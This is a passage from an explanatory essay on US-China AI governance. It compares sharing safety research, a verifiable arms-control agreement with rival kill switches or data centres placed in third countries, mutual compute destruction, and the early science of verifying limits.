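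Sharing safety information would go further. Under the proposal by Lifland and colleagues, companies would publish nearly all the code and results from the quarter of their compute reserved for safety. Chinese labs could then use American safety methods and would have some evidence that American companies were doing the safety work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favours opening up AI research in general, so that people could learn which parts are frightening and stop doing them. That would reveal more, but it would also give Chinese labs far more to build on. Even safety methods can make a model more useful, so any form of sharing would change the lead at least slightly.

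#### Limits that both sides can check

The most ambitious idea is AI Futures Project's Plan A, an arms control agreement between the United States and China that would eventually include every country with a major AI programme. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. Neither side would then have to worry that the other was cutting corners to get ahead.

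Plan A is also designed so that neither side would gain by cheating. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the compute the other had built since signing it. One method is a kill switch controlled by the rival. Another is to put new data centres in third countries (American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example), where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk of a world war. This partly solves the commitment problem, because neither country would have to rely on the other's promises.

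Plan A would give up a large American lead by deliberately letting several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that no project got overwhelmingly far ahead. China would have agreed to this arrangement and could check it, unlike a modest lead that America kept by itself.

Greenblatt mentions a simpler deal, in which each side destroys a large fraction of its compute. If both destroyed half, a sixteenfold American advantage in compute would still be sixteenfold, and AI would advance more slowly in both countries. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, but China might refuse because it would be agreeing to stay roughly as far behind as it was.

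More detailed limits are harder to check. Singer describes the science of verification as being at an early stage, and it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends developing that science now so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements later. It also recommends extending the American lead over China in the meantime.

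The two halves of that plan conflict if America extends its lead by cutting off more chips, because China would come to the negotiations with a new grievance. If Singer is right that China will take pacing seriously once it sees dangerous behaviour in its own models, a longer American lead would delay that change, but it would also give the United States more time to wait for it.
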